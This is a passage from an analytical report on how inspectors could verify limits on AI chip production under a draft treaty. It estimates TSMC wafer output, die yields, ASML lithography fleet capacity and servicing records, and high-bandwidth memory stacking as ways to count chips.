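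Outsiders don't know precisely how much TSMC can make. TrendForce cites an estimate of 120,000 to 130,000 3-nanometer wafers a month at the end of 2025. Global Semi Research, a newsletter drawing on an interview with an industry expert, puts the figure at more than 150,000. If every wafer in the gap carried H100-sized dies, the two estimates would differ by at least 1.3 million dies a month before allowing for faulty ones. Inspectors could quickly settle the question if they had access to records of how many wafers the factory starts.

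### From wafers to dies

The logic die of an Nvidia H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters. A 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 87 times that area, but dies are rectangular and the wafer is round, so many positions at the edge are incomplete. A standard approximation is

candidate dies per wafer ≈ π*d*² ÷ 4*A* − π*d* ÷ √(2*A*)

where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* the area of the die. For the H100 this gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63.5. Ten thousand wafers therefore carry about 635,000 candidates.

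How many of the dies work depends on the yield. If inspectors know only that the yield is between 65 and 75 percent, the 10,000 wafers could hold anywhere from 413,000 to 476,000 good dies. The difference, about 63,500 dies, is 40 percent of the 160,000 H100-equivalents that a state would need for a six-month training run of 10^27 operations. Global Semi Research gives 25,000 wafers a month as TSMC's standard capacity for one plant. If a plant of that size made only H100 dies, the same uncertainty about yield would amount to about 159,000 dies a month.

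A ten-point uncertainty in yield is plausible because large dies are sensitive to defects. In the simplest model, yield is *e*^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter and *A* is the die area, now in square centimeters. If *D* rises from 0.03 to 0.05, the H100's yield falls from 78 to 67 percent. The same change lowers the yield of a one-square-centimeter phone processor by only two points.

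Which chips count as working is also partly a commercial decision. Manufacturers sell partly defective processors as cheaper models, as the encyclopedia article *Semiconductor device fabrication* explains. Nvidia switches on 132 of the 144 processing blocks on an H100 die, so a die with a few bad blocks can still become a full-price chip. Nvidia might scrap a die with more bad blocks that a government could still use to train a model in secret.

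Counting the tested dies removes most of this doubt. Suppose the test records for the 10,000 wafers list 444,000 good dies and 190,000 rejects. The inspectors no longer have to estimate the yield, but they must check that the rejects are bad. If they retest 300 rejects at random and none work, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the rejects are usable. That leaves at most about 1,900 dies in doubt, compared with 63,500 before.

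For this to hold, the inspectors must use their own test limits, because an operator could set limits that make good dies fail. They must also use a looser definition of a usable die than Nvidia's, and then watch the rejects being crushed.

Inspectors would still have to account for wafers that never reach the tester. At 70 percent yield, 160,000 good H100 dies come from about 3,600 wafers, or 144 lots. A plant starting 25,000 wafers a month starts that many in a little over four days. Falsely recording lots as scrapped could therefore hide far more dies than misreporting the yield, so inspectors should ask to see broken wafers as well as failed dies.

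### Telling AI dies from phone and server dies

AI dies share their production lines with phone, computer and networking chips, and TSMC's sales categories don't separate AI chips from the rest. High-performance computing made up 68 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones 21 percent, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣*, but the high-performance computing category includes ordinary processors for computers and servers.

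Inspectors could usually tell AI chips from other chips by looking at the wafer. A wafer of one-square-centimeter phone processors holds about 640 dies, ten times as many as a wafer of H100s, and the difference is visible without a microscope. According to the draft treaty's notes, inspectors could identify current AI chips by their large memory capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main arithmetic in AI. The memory isn't attached yet when a wafer leaves the fab, but the die already has the connections for it along its edges.

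Inspectors who judged chips by die size alone would flag some that aren't AI chips and miss some that are. Some networking chips are as large as an H100, while AMD's MI300X, an AI chip, spreads its calculation across eight small dies. Inspectors would have to look at the layout, or match the lot to a mask set whose design they had already examined. A rule based on size would also encourage designers to use smaller dies.

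A state without access to the newest fabs could use older ones. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, on a 7-nanometer process, and an A100 has just under a third of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A state would need about 507,000 A100s to match 160,000 H100s, along with more electricity and networking. That would be expensive, but a government could plausibly do it, so leaving 7-nanometer plants out of inspections would be a serious gap.

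The draft treaty sets its threshold for "advanced computer chips" at 28 nanometers, a much older generation, and would restrict their sale to states outside the agreement. Inspecting every plant that meets that threshold would also bring in Dresden and TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto, which makes 28- and 22-nanometer chips for uses that have little to do with AI. TSMC's *Fab Capacity* puts the company's total capacity at more than 17 million wafers in 2025, and even at the end of that year its 3-nanometer lines were running at about a tenth of that rate.

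### Could a state hide a fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that nobody can build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today because it would have to be too large and too complex. Evidence from legal fabs supports them. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, says a contract chipmaker needs two to three years to build a fab and another one to two to reach mass production (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan*, 2026), so satellites could photograph a covert site for several years before it mass-produced chips. TSMC expects to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new plant and equipment in 2026 alone.

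A working fab is also hard to disguise. It runs day and night and needs a steady supply of electricity and very pure water, so it has power lines, a water treatment plant and waste heat. Wasil and colleagues expect remote sensing to detect chip factories by their appearance and heat. Fabs also depend on specialty gases such as helium and hydrogen, and trade data might reveal a new buyer. This sign is weaker because a government could stockpile gas in advance. TSMC holds stocks and buys from several sources, and in April 2026 it expected the conflict in the Middle East to have little short-term effect on its production, according to Focus Taiwan.

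A secret chip factory may have more trouble finding engineers than stockpiling gas. TSMC opens new plants by transferring know-how from its existing ones, and few engineers outside Taiwan, South Korea and the United States have run a leading-edge line. Musk admits to considerable uncertainty about Terafab's schedule, even though the project has his money and no need for secrecy. A secret project would have to recruit the same kind of engineers without their former colleagues noticing. It would also need lithography machines, and only one company makes the most advanced ones.

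Barnett and colleagues rate the technology as ready both for spotting new fabs and for confirming that a fab has shut down, which satellite images and electricity readings can show. They give routine fab inspections only a medium grade, meaning they would need significant work to become practical. A complete ban on new AI chips would therefore be easier to verify than a cap if the fabs closed. If they stayed open to make phone chips, inspectors would still have to go inside.

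A secret fab could be small enough to weaken the argument from size, because it wouldn't need to compete with TSMC. With 70 percent yield, a line making only 1,000 wafers a month, a tenth of the output of TSMC's smallest class of fab, would produce 160,000 H100 dies in under four months. Such a line would still be hard to build, because it would need the full range of machines and the skill to use them, and a newcomer's yield would probably be very low. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that covert fabs will become feasible if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, although they expect hidden data centers to become a problem first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the period in which chipmaking is concentrated enough to control is already getting shorter.

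For now, a cheating government would do better to hide extra production inside a declared fab than to build a secret one. TSMC can convert a 5-nanometer line to 3 nanometers fairly cheaply because 85 to 90 percent of the machines stay the same. A government with a cooperative fab could run a few hundred extra lots and describe them as phone chips. Satellites couldn't catch this because nothing would change outside the building, so inspectors inside declared fabs are easier to justify than a large effort to find secret ones.

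### The objection from trade secrets

TSMC makes chips for companies that compete with one another, and Wei counts its customers' trust among its main advantages. An inspector who could read everything in a fab would learn its yields, its machine settings and the designs of unreleased products. That knowledge would be very valuable if the inspector came from a country trying to build its own leading-edge fabs. TSMC is guarded even with possible partners, and in its talks with Terafab it has insisted on operating any shared factory itself.

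Baker expects objections of this kind and points out that nuclear-armed states overcame similar ones, even telling each other where their missile bases were. But the locations of TSMC's fabs are public, and the company wants to protect the process inside them.

A closer precedent is how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants. Its inspectors tour the site, agree on a plan, and then check equipment and records. Under its managed-access rules, the host can cover sensitive equipment if it finds another way to answer the inspectors' question. Wasil and colleagues propose similar limits for AI inspections.

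Inspectors could treat the clean room as a closed box, counting blank wafers going in and finished or broken wafers coming out without seeing any machine settings. The 1987 missile treaty worked in a similar way, with inspectors weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles at the gate. Inspectors at a fab would also need access to the mask records and the test room, but they would not need to examine the manufacturing process itself.

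Inspectors couldn't avoid learning the yield, the share of dies that pass testing, because they would know both the number of dies on the wafers and the number that passed. The agreement could only limit who sees the figure, for example by having a neutral body hold each plant's counts and give governments just the totals. Firms would have to trust that body about as much as they trust their own employees.

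*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oxford, recommends neutral verifiers of this sort, together with methods of sharing data that keep the sensitive parts private. It examines ways to attack a chip during its design and manufacture and concludes that no single defence is enough. It therefore proposes using several at once, with the strictest for chips where an attack would do most harm. The paper deals with whether a chip has been tampered with, not how many chips exist. A census could borrow the institutions and the stricter checks for more important products, but it would need its own methods for finding unreported lots.

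*Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) describes software that helps outside laboratories examine the circuits in a dismantled chip. The fab trains the software in-house on artificial images that distort the real design, then shares the software without the images. In tests, a model trained only on artificial images did better on real images than one trained on the few real images available. Inspectors might use something similar to recognise AI dies, but they should not rely on software trained by the fab they are inspecting.

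The United States already asks commercial fabs for evidence of this kind when it buys chips for defence. The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* quotes Congress on "quantifiable assurance", which uses data from each step of commercial design and production while protecting the designs. In August 2026, the National Security Agency published the first of three planned levels of assurance for custom chips, according to Rambus, a chip design company. So the data exist, and firms will share some of them with a government that buys their chips. A rival government's inspectors would not be customers, and they would be looking for things the firms might want to hide.

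## Can lithography machines and their servicing records reveal how many chips are made?

Lithography machines limit how many wafers a fab can print, and almost all the advanced ones come from one Dutch company, ASML. Inspectors need evidence from outside the fab to check the operator's own records, and ASML's delivery and servicing records could provide it. These records are much better evidence of a fab's capacity than of its actual output, and in China they are becoming less complete.

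### Two kinds of machine

A lithography machine uses light to project the pattern on a mask onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive film. It prints one small area at a time until it has covered the wafer. A machine beside it, the coater track, applies the photoresist beforehand and develops the pattern afterwards. Each pass of a wafer through the lithography machine is called an exposure, and a wafer needs many because a chip has dozens of layers.

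The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer detail. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines fire a laser at molten tin to make light with a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometers. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Fabs can still make 7-nanometer chips with immersion machines, but only by multi-patterning, which builds up one dense layer through several exposures with extra etching and deposition in between.

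ASML is the only maker of EUV machines for commercial fabs (International Business Times, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). It also has an estimated 98.7 percent of the immersion market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Nikon, its Japanese rival, sold 11 immersion machines in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next.

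ASML shipped 48 EUV and 131 immersion machines in 2025, up from 44 and 129 in 2024 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*). ASML (2026) puts its 2026 capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion machines. It plans to increase both by 30 percent in 2027 and is looking into another 30 percent in 2028. In the third quarter of 2026, it sold 17 EUV and 45 immersion machines (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter*, 2026).

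These numbers are small enough for inspectors to check every new machine. The number already in use is harder to find because ASML's quarterly results include how many machines it sells but not how many its customers still run. TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) gives the closest public figure for China, about 1,400 in November 2023, but this includes older types of lithography machine and machines that only measure wafers.

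Sales give a rough idea of how many immersion machines China has. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. If the share was the same for immersion machines, China bought about 90 of them in 2024 alone. It has no EUV machines from ASML, because the Dutch government agreed with the first Trump administration in 2019 to keep them out of China.

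### From machines to wafers

The most wafers a fleet can print in a month is

wafers a month = machines × wafers an hour × hours × uptime ÷ exposures per wafer

ASML's earlier EUV model exposes 160 wafers an hour. If it runs 80 percent of a 720-hour month and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, one machine can complete the EUV exposures for about 4,600 wafers a month (160 × 720 × 0.8 ÷ 20).

Tom's Hardware cites a comparison in which a 7-nanometer process using immersion machines without EUV needs about 19 multi-patterning masks, against about 10 for a similar process with EUV. ASML gives the record output of one immersion model, the NXT:2000i, as 4,600 wafers a day. At 80 percent uptime and 19 exposures per wafer, one machine could process about 5,800 wafers a month. This estimate is too high because the 19 masks cover only the multi-patterned layers up to the second layer of wiring, and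 other layers also need immersion exposures. The table includes a case with an assumed 40 exposures per wafer to show how much the extra exposures reduce output.

| Machine | Wafers an hour | Uptime | Exposures per wafer | Wafers a month per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier EUV model | 160 | 80% | 20 | 4,600 |
| Current EUV model | 230 | 80% | 20 | 6,600 |
| EUV model due in early 2027 | 260 | 80% | 20 | 7,500 |
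| Immersion, 7 nm | 192 | 80% | 19 | 5,800 |
| Immersion, 7 nm | 192 | 97% | 19 | 7,000 |
| Immersion, 7 nm | 192 | 80% | 40 | 2,800 |

The 97 percent comes from the product page *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, where ASML claims worldwide uptime above that level for another immersion model. Uptime is the share of time a machine is able to run. Fabs also leave working machines idle, and SemiAnalysis' *Lithography intensity and long term* puts their long-term utilisation at around 80 percent.

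All these figures are upper bounds, because a shortage of customers or of other equipment, such as etching machines, can keep output well below what the lithography fleet allows. Fabs also use some exposures on test wafers and reprinted layers. The machines make other kinds of chips as well as AI chips, and memory makers accounted for 46 percent of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

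The bound is very loose for China. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an article in *American Affairs*, estimates that SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, has enough ASML machines to print roughly 70,000 advanced wafers a month. By the table's figures, that would take only 12 to 25 immersion machines. The 90 or so that China may have bought in 2024 could print between 250,000 and 520,000 such wafers a month if they did nothing else. Most of China's machines must be making older logic chips or memory, but counting the machines would not reveal this.

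Even where the fleet is well known, small errors in the other terms matter. If a group of fabs can print 150,000 wafers a month at 80 percent uptime, it can print about 159,400 at 85 percent. The difference is more than two and a half times the 3,600 wafers needed to make a significant quantity of 160,000 H100 dies.

The bound also rises without new machines, because ASML sells upgrades for those already installed. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* reports a significant number of upgrades to the current EUV model in 2025. According to ASML's *Earnings Call Transcript*, that model raised output by more than a third, from 160 to 220 wafers an hour. Inspectors would therefore have to record each machine's version and update the record after every upgrade.

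Still, a complete list of machines would be useful. If a monitored state declared more wafers than its machines could print, inspectors would know that the list or the declaration was wrong. A missing EUV machine would also be serious, since one early model running full time could print the EUV layers for 3,600 wafers in a little over three weeks. The list would also give early warning of growth in production capacity. Heise's *Lithography systems* puts the time from delivery of a machine to the sale of chips from a new production line at more than a year.

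### What the vendor learns

When ASML installs a machine, it learns which building the machine is in and how the customer has set it up. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, used this kind of knowledge to dismiss the idea that customers in China were stockpiling machines, telling reporters that the ones ASML ships "are actually in a chips factory", according to Parameter's *ASML stock surges on earnings beat while China concerns emerge*.

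ASML keeps learning about a machine after selling it because the machine needs spare parts, software updates and repairs throughout its life. Orders for parts that wear out with use, such as components of the light source, roughly indicate how heavily a machine is used. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* attributes part of that year's 26 percent growth in service and upgrade sales to some customers using their machines more heavily. But the growing number of machines and the sale of upgrades also contributed, so total service revenue is a poor measure of use, and inspectors would need the records of individual machines.

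Field engineers can see whether a machine is running and whether anyone has modified it, and they may notice new machines nearby. They probably visit far more often than any government official could. According to the Select Committee, American officials who want to check where a machine has gone in China need permission from the Chinese authorities, which can take weeks or months, and Chinese security staff escort them.

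The most detailed evidence is in the machine's logs, which record the wafers it exposes. Vendors read such data remotely to diagnose faults, although they receive only what the customer allows. Besides calculating capacity, inspectors with access to the logs could compare the number of exposures a fab made with the number its declared production required.

If a fab declares 100,000 wafers in a month, each with 20 EUV exposures, the logs should show 2 million exposures. If they show 2.1 million, the extra 100,000 would be enough for 5,000 undeclared wafers. An honest fab would also have some extra exposures from test wafers and reprinted layers. To notice 3,600 undeclared wafers in that month, inspectors would have to know the normal excess to within about 3.6 percent of total exposures. Averaging over several months would make the normal excess easier to estimate, but a cheating fab could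 spread its undeclared wafers over the same months.

Inspectors can't tell AI chips from phone chips by counting exposures alone, but they could if the logs identified the mask used for each exposure and they also had the fab's mask records. An operator could tamper with the logs or disconnect the machine, but would then have to make the false logs match the spare parts the machine used and what engineers saw on their visits.

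Customers can also move machines after delivery. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, describe two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One was under US restrictions, while the other could still import equipment. They add that a company can have machines delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab. The joined buildings are a bigger problem for export controls than for an agreement, because inspectors could treat them as one material balance area. Inspectors would still have to find any machine that had left the area.

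ASML would have reasons not to cooperate. Servicing and upgrades brought in about 30 percent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and customers might take their business elsewhere if its engineers informed on them. China would also be unlikely to accept a company from a US ally as an inspector. A more acceptable arrangement might require every vendor to send a neutral inspectorate the same short report on each machine, with the fab's knowledge. The report could include the machine's location, version and number of exposures, but not its settings.

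### Would a ban on servicing help or hurt?

Patel and colleagues reported in October 2024 that US rules prohibited American citizens and companies from servicing restricted equipment. The Netherlands and Japan had generally matched American bans on selling particular machines to China as a whole, but not the American rules aimed at named companies or at what a fab makes. Some Chinese fabs could therefore still get equipment from those countries that an American firm could not supply. In 2026, the Select Committee still recommended that the State Department press allies to raise their controls to the American level.

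ASML needs Dutch licences for part of this work. According to *Innovation under Pressure*, it had to reapply for licences to ship DUV equipment to China and to support the machines already there. Tom's Hardware reports that Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, has said the company can service most of its machines in China but can't use export-controlled spare parts of American origin. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* criticizes controls on advanced DUV machines for applying only to particular Chinese companies and leaving the rest of the country free to buy them.

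The main change proposed in 2026 is the MATCH Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in April. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) says it would ban selling immersion machines to SMIC and four other Chinese companies, ban servicing the machines they already have, and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to follow. Tom's Hardware's article on Aishengna instead describes a ban on exporting and servicing immersion machines anywhere in China, while the Select Committee says the servicing ban applies to advanced fabs. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April, and IFP later said it was slated for inclusion in the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress had not passed it when ASML reported its results in mid-October.

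Patel and colleagues estimated that if the United States blocked sales and service for all equipment with any American content, existing Chinese fabs would be severely handicapped, if not inoperable, within six months. The threat of such a ban could therefore discourage breakout, in which a state leaves or openly breaks an agreement and runs its existing factories at full speed. But the state could still make chips for months after a ban began, and longer if it had stored spare parts.

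The estimate is also two years old, and Chinese fabs have prepared since then. The Select Committee cites a December 2025 Financial Times report that they were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand components and hiring outside engineers to work on site. The upgrades helped fabs keep making 7-nanometer chips without buying new restricted machines. They also made ASML's records less accurate, because a machine listed as an old model may now perform like a newer one.

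A ban in peacetime would push more fabs toward these engineers. ASML's staff would leave at once, ending the parts orders, the visits and any remote data, while production would decline more slowly. Production might recover if the substitute engineers were good enough, but the information would still be lost. A ban would also increase demand for Chinese machines. *Innovation under Pressure* argues that American controls have already done this by giving Chinese toolmakers customers and production experience they would otherwise have struggled to get.

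Whether a servicing ban is worth the lost information depends on whether China is a monitored state. If China has accepted no limits and shares no data, a ban would lose only what ASML can tell its own government, and slowing production may well matter more. Under an agreement, it would be more useful for vendors to service machines only as long as the fab let them report. This would work only while Chinese fabs need the vendors, so an early ban could use up that leverage before negotiators could use it.

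### How long will the records cover the machines?

ASML sold 25 used machines in the first nine months of 2026. It presumably knows where they went, but other dealers also sell used machines. *Innovation under Pressure* reports that Huawei, the technology company at the centre of China's chip programme, equipped its fabs partly with ASML machines shipped in 2023 and 2024, probably including some bought through intermediaries. An agreement's baseline would therefore have to include a physical count of lithography machines.

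A Chinese EUV machine would remove the clearest limit on the country's most advanced production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secure laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. According to TrendForce, the prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light. In September 2026 TrendForce still described it as having produced no working chip. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the programme. The government wants chips from the machine by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

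Generating EUV light is still far from making chips with it. Tom's Hardware's article on tool roadmaps reports that one Chinese team has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, against roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. Another team converts 3.42 percent of its laser energy into EUV light and needs about 5.5 percent for commercial use. *Innovation under Pressure* adds that old DUV machines can supply parts such as wafer handling and vibration control, but not the mirrors or the rest of the optical path, and that China has no spare EUV machines to take apart. The Tom's Hardware article questions the reliability of the Reuters report and says industry observers have seen no independent proof of the light source. It also cites a more optimistic, unverified account that limited production could begin in 2027.

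Chinese immersion machines are closer to use. In July 2026 Reuters named Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, as the maker of the first ones to enter production. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) reports a target of around five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. SMIC and two other chipmakers are due to receive the first machines for testing. The machines reportedly reach 7 nanometers with multi-patterning, but nobody has published their speed or accuracy, and many key components still come from Japan.

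If all 25 machines arrived, ran at half the speed of ASML's and needed 40 exposures per wafer, they could print about 35,000 wafers a month. That would be half of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity, and none of it would appear in ASML's records. Actual output would probably be lower. SMEE, the older Chinese lithography company whose engineers Aishengna reportedly absorbed, planned to finish a 28-nanometer immersion machine in 2022 and missed that date by about three years.

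AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* predicts a commercially viable Chinese immersion machine for 7-nanometer chips between 2032 and 2038, with a median of 2035. It measures how long the world's chip industry took between earlier milestones, such as the 30 years from the first DUV research machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7-nanometer production in 2018, and applies the same gaps to China. This method may overestimate the time needed by a country that can study existing machines and hire former ASML engineers. Commercial viability is also a stricter test than inspectors need, because a government making chips in secret could tolerate slow machines and high costs.

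Aishengna could supply the same reports as ASML, but reports from a state-owned vendor would not be independent evidence. Inspectors might get that evidence from foreign suppliers of other things a lithography line needs. Tokyo Electron had 89 percent of the world market for coater tracks in 2022. Four Japanese companies supply 72.5 percent of the photoresist for 193-nanometer machines, and Chinese companies have under 1 percent of the market for the immersion version. A fab applies fresh resist before each exposure, so deliveries should rise and fall with the number of exposures, even on a Chinese machine. The measure is crude because the amount of resist used varies between processes and some is wasted. It will also work only until Chinese suppliers catch up. One of them, Xuzhou B&C, expects mass production of the country's core advanced resists to take about five years.

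## Would counting high-bandwidth memory count the AI chips?

High-bandwidth memory goes almost entirely into AI chips, whereas lithography machines print phone chips as well. If inspectors counted every stack of this memory, they could estimate fairly well how many leading AI chips Nvidia, Google and their competitors could make. They would still miss chips that use other kinds of memory and chips made with secretly stored stacks.

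### From DRAM wafer to finished stack

HBM starts as DRAM wafers from a fab much like any other memory fab. The main difference is the wiring between layers. Every die in a stack except the top one needs through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical metal connections that carry power and signals to the die above. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes the extra steps. Etching machines cut narrow holes in the wafer, and other machines fill the holes with metal. The fab then attaches the wafer to a carrier for support, grinds down its back until the ends of the vias show, and adds tiny solder bumps on both sides.

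After a saw separates the dies, bonding machines stack eight or twelve of them on a base die, a logic chip that connects the stack to the processor. The vias are about 40 thousandths of a millimeter apart, so the machines must place each die to within a few thousandths. SK Hynix melts the solder in batches and fills the gaps in a single molding step, while Samsung and Micron press and heat each layer in turn. The maker then tests the stacks and ships them to the plant that will join them to processors.

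Each extra layer adds a bond that can fail and ruin the stack. If each bond has a 99 percent chance of working, about 92 percent of eight-die stacks will work (0.99^8), and about 89 percent of twelve-die stacks. Patel and colleagues think makers lose even more at the wafer stage.

### Turning an ordinary DRAM line into an HBM line

An ordinary DRAM fab can be converted to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so inspectors would have to watch both kinds of fab. According to Patel and colleagues, the main bottleneck is the supply of tools for making through-silicon vias (TSVs), and the industry now measures HBM capacity by how many wafers can go through the TSV steps. An inspectorate could therefore keep a list of TSV tools like the one for lithography machines.

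Once the tools arrive, converting a DRAM line to high-bandwidth memory could take only a few months. *With this year's memory sold out, SK hynix moves ahead* (Park, 2026) reports that SK Hynix began installing equipment in the first cleanroom of its new M15X fab in October 2025 and planned to reach mass production by February 2026. Converting a working DRAM line shouldn't take much longer, because most of the machines are already there. Changing back to ordinary DRAM is probably easier, since the line can skip the TSV steps.

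Makers can also convert other packaging lines to stack memory. Samsung is gradually switching equipment at its Cheonan plant from packaging Exynos phone processors to HBM (Tsai, 2026, *Samsung's Cheonan plant reallocates packaging capacity from Exynos to HBM*). A plant that now packages only phone chips could therefore be stacking memory next year.

Inspectors in a DRAM fab could recognize most HBM wafers by their vias and the bumps on both sides. The top die of each stack has neither feature, so an operator could pass off wafers of top dies as ordinary DRAM. The operator would still have to explain the other seven or eleven dies in each stack.

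Bonding-machine makers' records are a source of evidence from outside the memory makers, as ASML's records are for lithography. Hanmi, a South Korean toolmaker, had a near monopoly on the bonders used for HBM when Patel and colleagues wrote in August 2025. Earlier that year, it withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix in a dispute over orders to a competitor. Patel and colleagues estimate that without them, SK Hynix would have been unable to ship its main products within months, if not weeks. But several other toolmakers were already trying to break the monopoly, and if they succeed, Hanmi's records will cover fewer HBM lines.

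### Where the memory makers work

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control 97 percent of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). CXMT, the leading Chinese DRAM maker, is trying to join them. In the first quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 58 percent of HBM revenue, and Samsung and Micron had 21 percent each, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). The two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, together earned 79 percent, so an agreement that counted memory would need South Korea's cooperation as much as one that counted logic dies would need Taiwan's.

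| Company and site | Function | Current state | Planned expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, Icheon, South Korea | HBM production | Making HBM in volume since 2015 | |
| SK Hynix, Cheongju, South Korea (M15X) | DRAM wafers | Production ramping up in 2026 | About 50,000 wafers a month by mid-2027 |
| SK Hynix, Cheongju, South Korea (P&T7) | Memory packaging, including stacking | Construction due to start in April 2026 | Completion at the end of 2027 |
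| SK Hynix, Yongin, South Korea | Wafer fabs | Under construction | First cleanroom in February 2027, four fabs in all |
| SK Hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | Stacking and test | Under construction | Production from the third quarter of 2029 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek, South Korea | DRAM wafers and HBM base dies | Four fabs running | A fifth fab in 2028 |
| Samsung, Cheonan, South Korea | Stacking | Converting phone-chip equipment | |
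| Samsung, Onyang, South Korea | Memory assembly and test | Running | An HBM-only packaging plant in June 2028 |
| Micron, Taiwan and Japan | DRAM wafers | Running | New HBM fabs in 2027 or later |

In *Samsung, SK hynix dramatically scaling up HBM production to meet rising demand*, Lee (2026) puts Samsung's HBM output at 170,000 wafers a month at the start of 2026 and expects it to reach 250,000 by the end of the year. Samsung broke ground at Onyang in November and brought the opening forward by a year, according to 이 (2026), in *[메가 프로젝트 첫 삽]'범용 조립'서 'AI 메모리 심장'으로…온양에 모인 삼성의 카드*. Argus Media reports that SK Hynix also moved up its first Yongin cleanroom by three months.

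Even with the expansion, inspectors would have only a few sites to visit. Adding capacity in other countries also takes years. SK Hynix broke ground in Indiana in August 2026 and plans to have the cleanroom ready by October 2028, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix to start HBM4E production in Indiana in 2029*. The plant will eventually handle several hundred thousand wafers a year.

SK Hynix's Indiana plant will stack DRAM dies from wafers made in South Korea (Lilly, 2026, *SK Hynix Begins $4B US Plant To Feed Insatiable AI Chip Demand*). Inspectors who counted stacks only in South Korea would miss Indiana's entire output, and if they counted only wafers, they would have to guess how many working stacks those wafers produced. They could instead match South Korean wafer shipments with Indiana's receipts, then count finished stacks as they leave the plant.

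### Counting at the stacking plant

A stacking plant is the best place to count HBM because each stack becomes a separate item there. Inspectors could count the stacks at the shipping dock without studying the layout of the vias, which is one of the makers' main trade secrets. There are also few buyers, so inspectors could easily match the plant's shipments with the buyers' receipts.

Inspectors can also count base dies, since each stack has exactly one. Samsung makes the base dies for HBM4, the newest generation in production, on its 4-nanometer logic lines. They took up 50 to 60 percent of that capacity as of August 2026, according to *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4* (Wang, 2026). Hardwareluxx's *Samsung* reports about 15,000 of 30,000 wafers a month, though Samsung itself publishes no figures. Suppose a stacking plant starts with no base dies, receives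 a million, ships 850,000 stacks, shows inspectors 120,000 failed stacks and has 20,000 base dies left. The other 10,000 base dies are unaccounted for and could have gone into enough stacks for 2,000 H100s.

The notes to the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, suggest starting with HBM production, logic fabrication and the steps that follow. As AI Frontiers points out, the United States has already been able to restrict memory sales to China because HBM is a separate part.

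Memory also takes more wafers than logic, which makes a large diversion harder to hide at a fab. A 16-gigabit die covers about 100 square millimeters, based on the density Patel and colleagues give for SK Hynix's HBM3, so a wafer holds about 640. A 16-gigabyte stack needs eight dies, and an H100 uses five working stacks and a dummy, according to SemiAnalysis. The memory for 160,000 H100s therefore takes 6.4 million good dies, or about 14,300 wafers at 70 percent yield, which is four times as many wafers as the logic takes. Still, Samsung alone was making that many HBM wafers every two and a half days at the start of 2026.

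### How many stacks make a chip?

Inspectors who want to convert stacks into computing power need to know which chip the stacks will go into:

stacks needed = (H100-equivalents ÷ H100-equivalents per chip) × stacks per chip

The table applies this to 160,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a six-month training run of 10^27 operations. The last two rows use 8-bit speeds from Epoch AI. The Nvidia average comes from Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, and assumes eight stacks on every chip.

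| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Stacks per chip | Chips needed | Stacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 5 | 160,000 | 800,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell generation | 2.5 | 8 | 64,000 | 512,000 |
| Nvidia average, 2026 | 3.9 | 8 | 41,000 | 328,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 4 | 320,000 | 1,280,000 |

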